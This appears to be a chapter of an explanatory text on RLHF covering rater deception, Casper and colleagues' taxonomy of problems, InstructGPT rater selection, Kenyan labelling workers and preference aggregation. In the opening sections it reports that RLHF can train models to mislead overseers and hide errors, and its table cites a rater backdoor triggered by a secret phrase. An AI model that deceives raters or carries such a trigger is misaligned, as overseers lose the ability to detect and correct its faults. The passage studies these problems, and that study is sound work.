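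### Removing faults or hiding them

A second objection is that RLHF makes a model's faults harder to see. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes a critic's warning that the method does whatever makes a person press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. Suppose a model often gives bad medical advice and gives it clumsily. If training improves the delivery faster than the advice itself, raters will complain less, and the developer may conclude that the problem is solved.

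Christiano replied that researchers can still study models that haven't had this training, and that they can also have poorly informed raters train a model and better-informed raters check its answers. In his view, RLHF helps safety research because it produces realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers.

The 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues did much of what he had in mind, and the results support both sides. RLHF had made wrong answers harder to recognise, but the researchers could measure this because they knew the right ones. For an assistant in ordinary use, experts with plenty of time could check a sample of answers from before and after RLHF. The training has removed faults if the experts find far fewer errors afterwards, but it has mostly hidden them if only the errors that ordinary raters notice have become rarer.

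Another commenter considered RLHF less safe than imitation because a model that only predicts human writing stays close to what a person might have written, while training for a reward moves it away. Christiano answered that nearly all the differences the commenter had in mind already appear after supervised fine-tuning. He thought equally useful models trained by the two methods probably differed little in safety, but that the question needed experiments.

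### Which problems better methods could solve

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the method's problems by whether they arise in collecting feedback, fitting the reward model or training the policy. They call a problem *tractable* if researchers could deal with it by doing RLHF better. Doing RLHF better can also reduce a *fundamental* problem, but overcoming it would require a different method. The table lists some of their examples for human feedback.

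| Problem | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters differ from the wider population | Tractable | Developers choose raters who agree with the researchers |
| A rater can sabotage the data | Tractable | A rater prefers harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears |
| Raters see only part of the result | Tractable | A robot hand only seems to grasp an object |
| People judge difficult work badly | Fundamental | Evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries |
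| People can be misled | Fundamental | A model sounds confident when it is wrong |
| Good feedback is expensive | Fundamental | Long conversations cost more to judge, so the data contain fewer of them |

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not firm. They class careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them. A rater who has the whole text but only three minutes to read it may also miss as much as one watching from a bad camera angle.

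The answer can depend on what counts as RLHF. If a language model points out errors and a person then chooses the better answer, one researcher might call this improved RLHF and another a different method. Christiano thinks many proposed remedies share RLHF's basic structure, since they still train models on costly judgements. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should combine RLHF with independent safeguards and disclose more about how they use it. Christiano never claimed that RLHF was enough on its own, so the two accounts conflict less than their titles might suggest.

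### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters

The raters became more important as the tasks grew broader. Judging Pong takes five minutes of practice, but InstructGPT's raters had to assess medical questions, political opinions and offensive jokes. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It selected them on four criteria:

1. How often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings.
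2. How often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers.
3. How well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. Which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge when identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice by their own judgement. They included the fourth because they wanted a team familiar with many groups and could not legally hire by demographic background.

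A test like this filters out careless raters, but it may also filter out careful people who disagree with the researchers. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect here, and cite studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, although the cause was unknown. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies without the test, and these raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the selected ones did. However, the test was meant to find people who recognise harmful text, and agreement on ordinary answers doesn't measure that ability.

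Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. Of these, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. By contrast, according to Casper and colleagues, 68% of the raters Anthropic selected were white, from an initial group that was 82% white. Both companies' models therefore learned from people who were not representative of the world's population.

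In a second survey, 17 of the 19 respondents said that OpenAI paid them fairly, and the other two were neutral. Eighteen found the work enjoyable. However, fewer than half of the raters are known to have responded, and those who disliked the work may have been less likely to do so. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the rates of pay.

### The Kenyan workers

Perrigo investigated a different task. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Around three dozen people labelled passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a program that detects such text, and later built it into ChatGPT as a filter. The work also helped remove toxic text from training data. These workers made ChatGPT safer, but they did not compare its answers or supply data for its reward model.

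Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour and senior ones up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. All four workers said that the texts had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Three said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift.

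Sama disputed parts of this. It said the target was 70 passages a shift, pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and workers could see a therapist at any time. The rest of the $12.50 covered costs such as supervisors and infrastructure, according to the company. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

Sama ended the contract eight months early. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate project, and said that OpenAI's instructions included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks, and others lost their jobs.

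The Kenyan workers' pay doesn't show what InstructGPT's raters earned, and the raters' satisfaction doesn't show what conditions were like at Sama. Problems in the wider industry go beyond low wages. Columbia Journalism Review describes Washington Post reporting on data workers whose employer routinely delayed or cancelled their payments.

### From general raters to specialists

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This was sensible when most requests were for stories, ideas or simple facts, but it left a gap in the training data on specialist topics, where mistakes are hardest to notice.

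The human work that Lambert describes, on tasks at the limit of what models can do, helps to fill this gap. It requires programmers, mathematicians, doctors or lawyers, who may write a problem with a checkable solution or a list of criteria for a good answer instead of choosing between two finished answers.

Hiring specialists as raters helps most with questions that have a right answer, because they are better at noticing a false proof or a dangerous dose. They are no more qualified than anyone else to decide how blunt a doctor should be with a frightened patient, and they represent an even narrower part of the population.

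### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose three patients ask for an explanation of the same diagnosis. Ana and Ben want a brief one, and Cara wants every detail. The table shows how useful, from 0 to 10, each would find three possible answers.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Detailed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

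The balanced answer has the highest average. But if each patient compares every pair of answers, brief beats both balanced and detailed by two votes to one, and balanced beats detailed by the same margin. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.47 for brief, 0 for balanced and −0.47 for detailed. The reward model scores the brief answer highest because the votes don't record how much each patient gains or loses. Cara would gain 7 points from switching to the balanced answer, while Ana and Ben would lose only 3 each.

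As with sycophancy, training then makes the policy give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and the KL penalty strength is 0.1, the best policy gives the brief answer about 99% of the time. Cara almost never gets the answer she wants, although she cast a third of the votes. A reward model could do better if its input identified the user, but in standard RLHF the input contains only the prompt and the answer.

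Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. This makes sense if only Cara will read the explanation. But once her votes count more than twice as much as each of the others', the detailed answer comes first, and Ana and Ben lose out instead of Cara. No weighting of these votes puts the balanced answer, which would be the compromise, clearly ahead, because nobody ranks it first.

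Another proposal is to choose the answer with the highest minimum score across people. In the example, this is the balanced answer, which gives everyone at least 7. But the method requires scores that are comparable between people, which comparisons alone don't provide. It also gives a very small group with extreme tastes a great deal of influence.

A developer could instead fit a separate reward model for each person or group, so that all three patients get the answer they rate at 10. The developer would need to know who made each judgement. Having several raters per comparison, which InstructGPT's data mostly lacked, also helps to distinguish a mistake from a personal taste or a view common in that rater's community.

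The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, provides some of the missing information. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. The dataset links their ratings to a survey of their backgrounds and views, so researchers can study who disagrees about what. But it averages 20 participants per country, far too few to represent most national populations, let alone the groups within them.

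Even with enough data, someone has to decide which differences a model should respect. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, which its users may not want. Users' preferences can also conflict with their interests, and personalisation can increase sycophancy. A model can safely adjust the length of an explanation to suit Cara, but it could harm her by changing the diagnosis to match what she hopes to hear.
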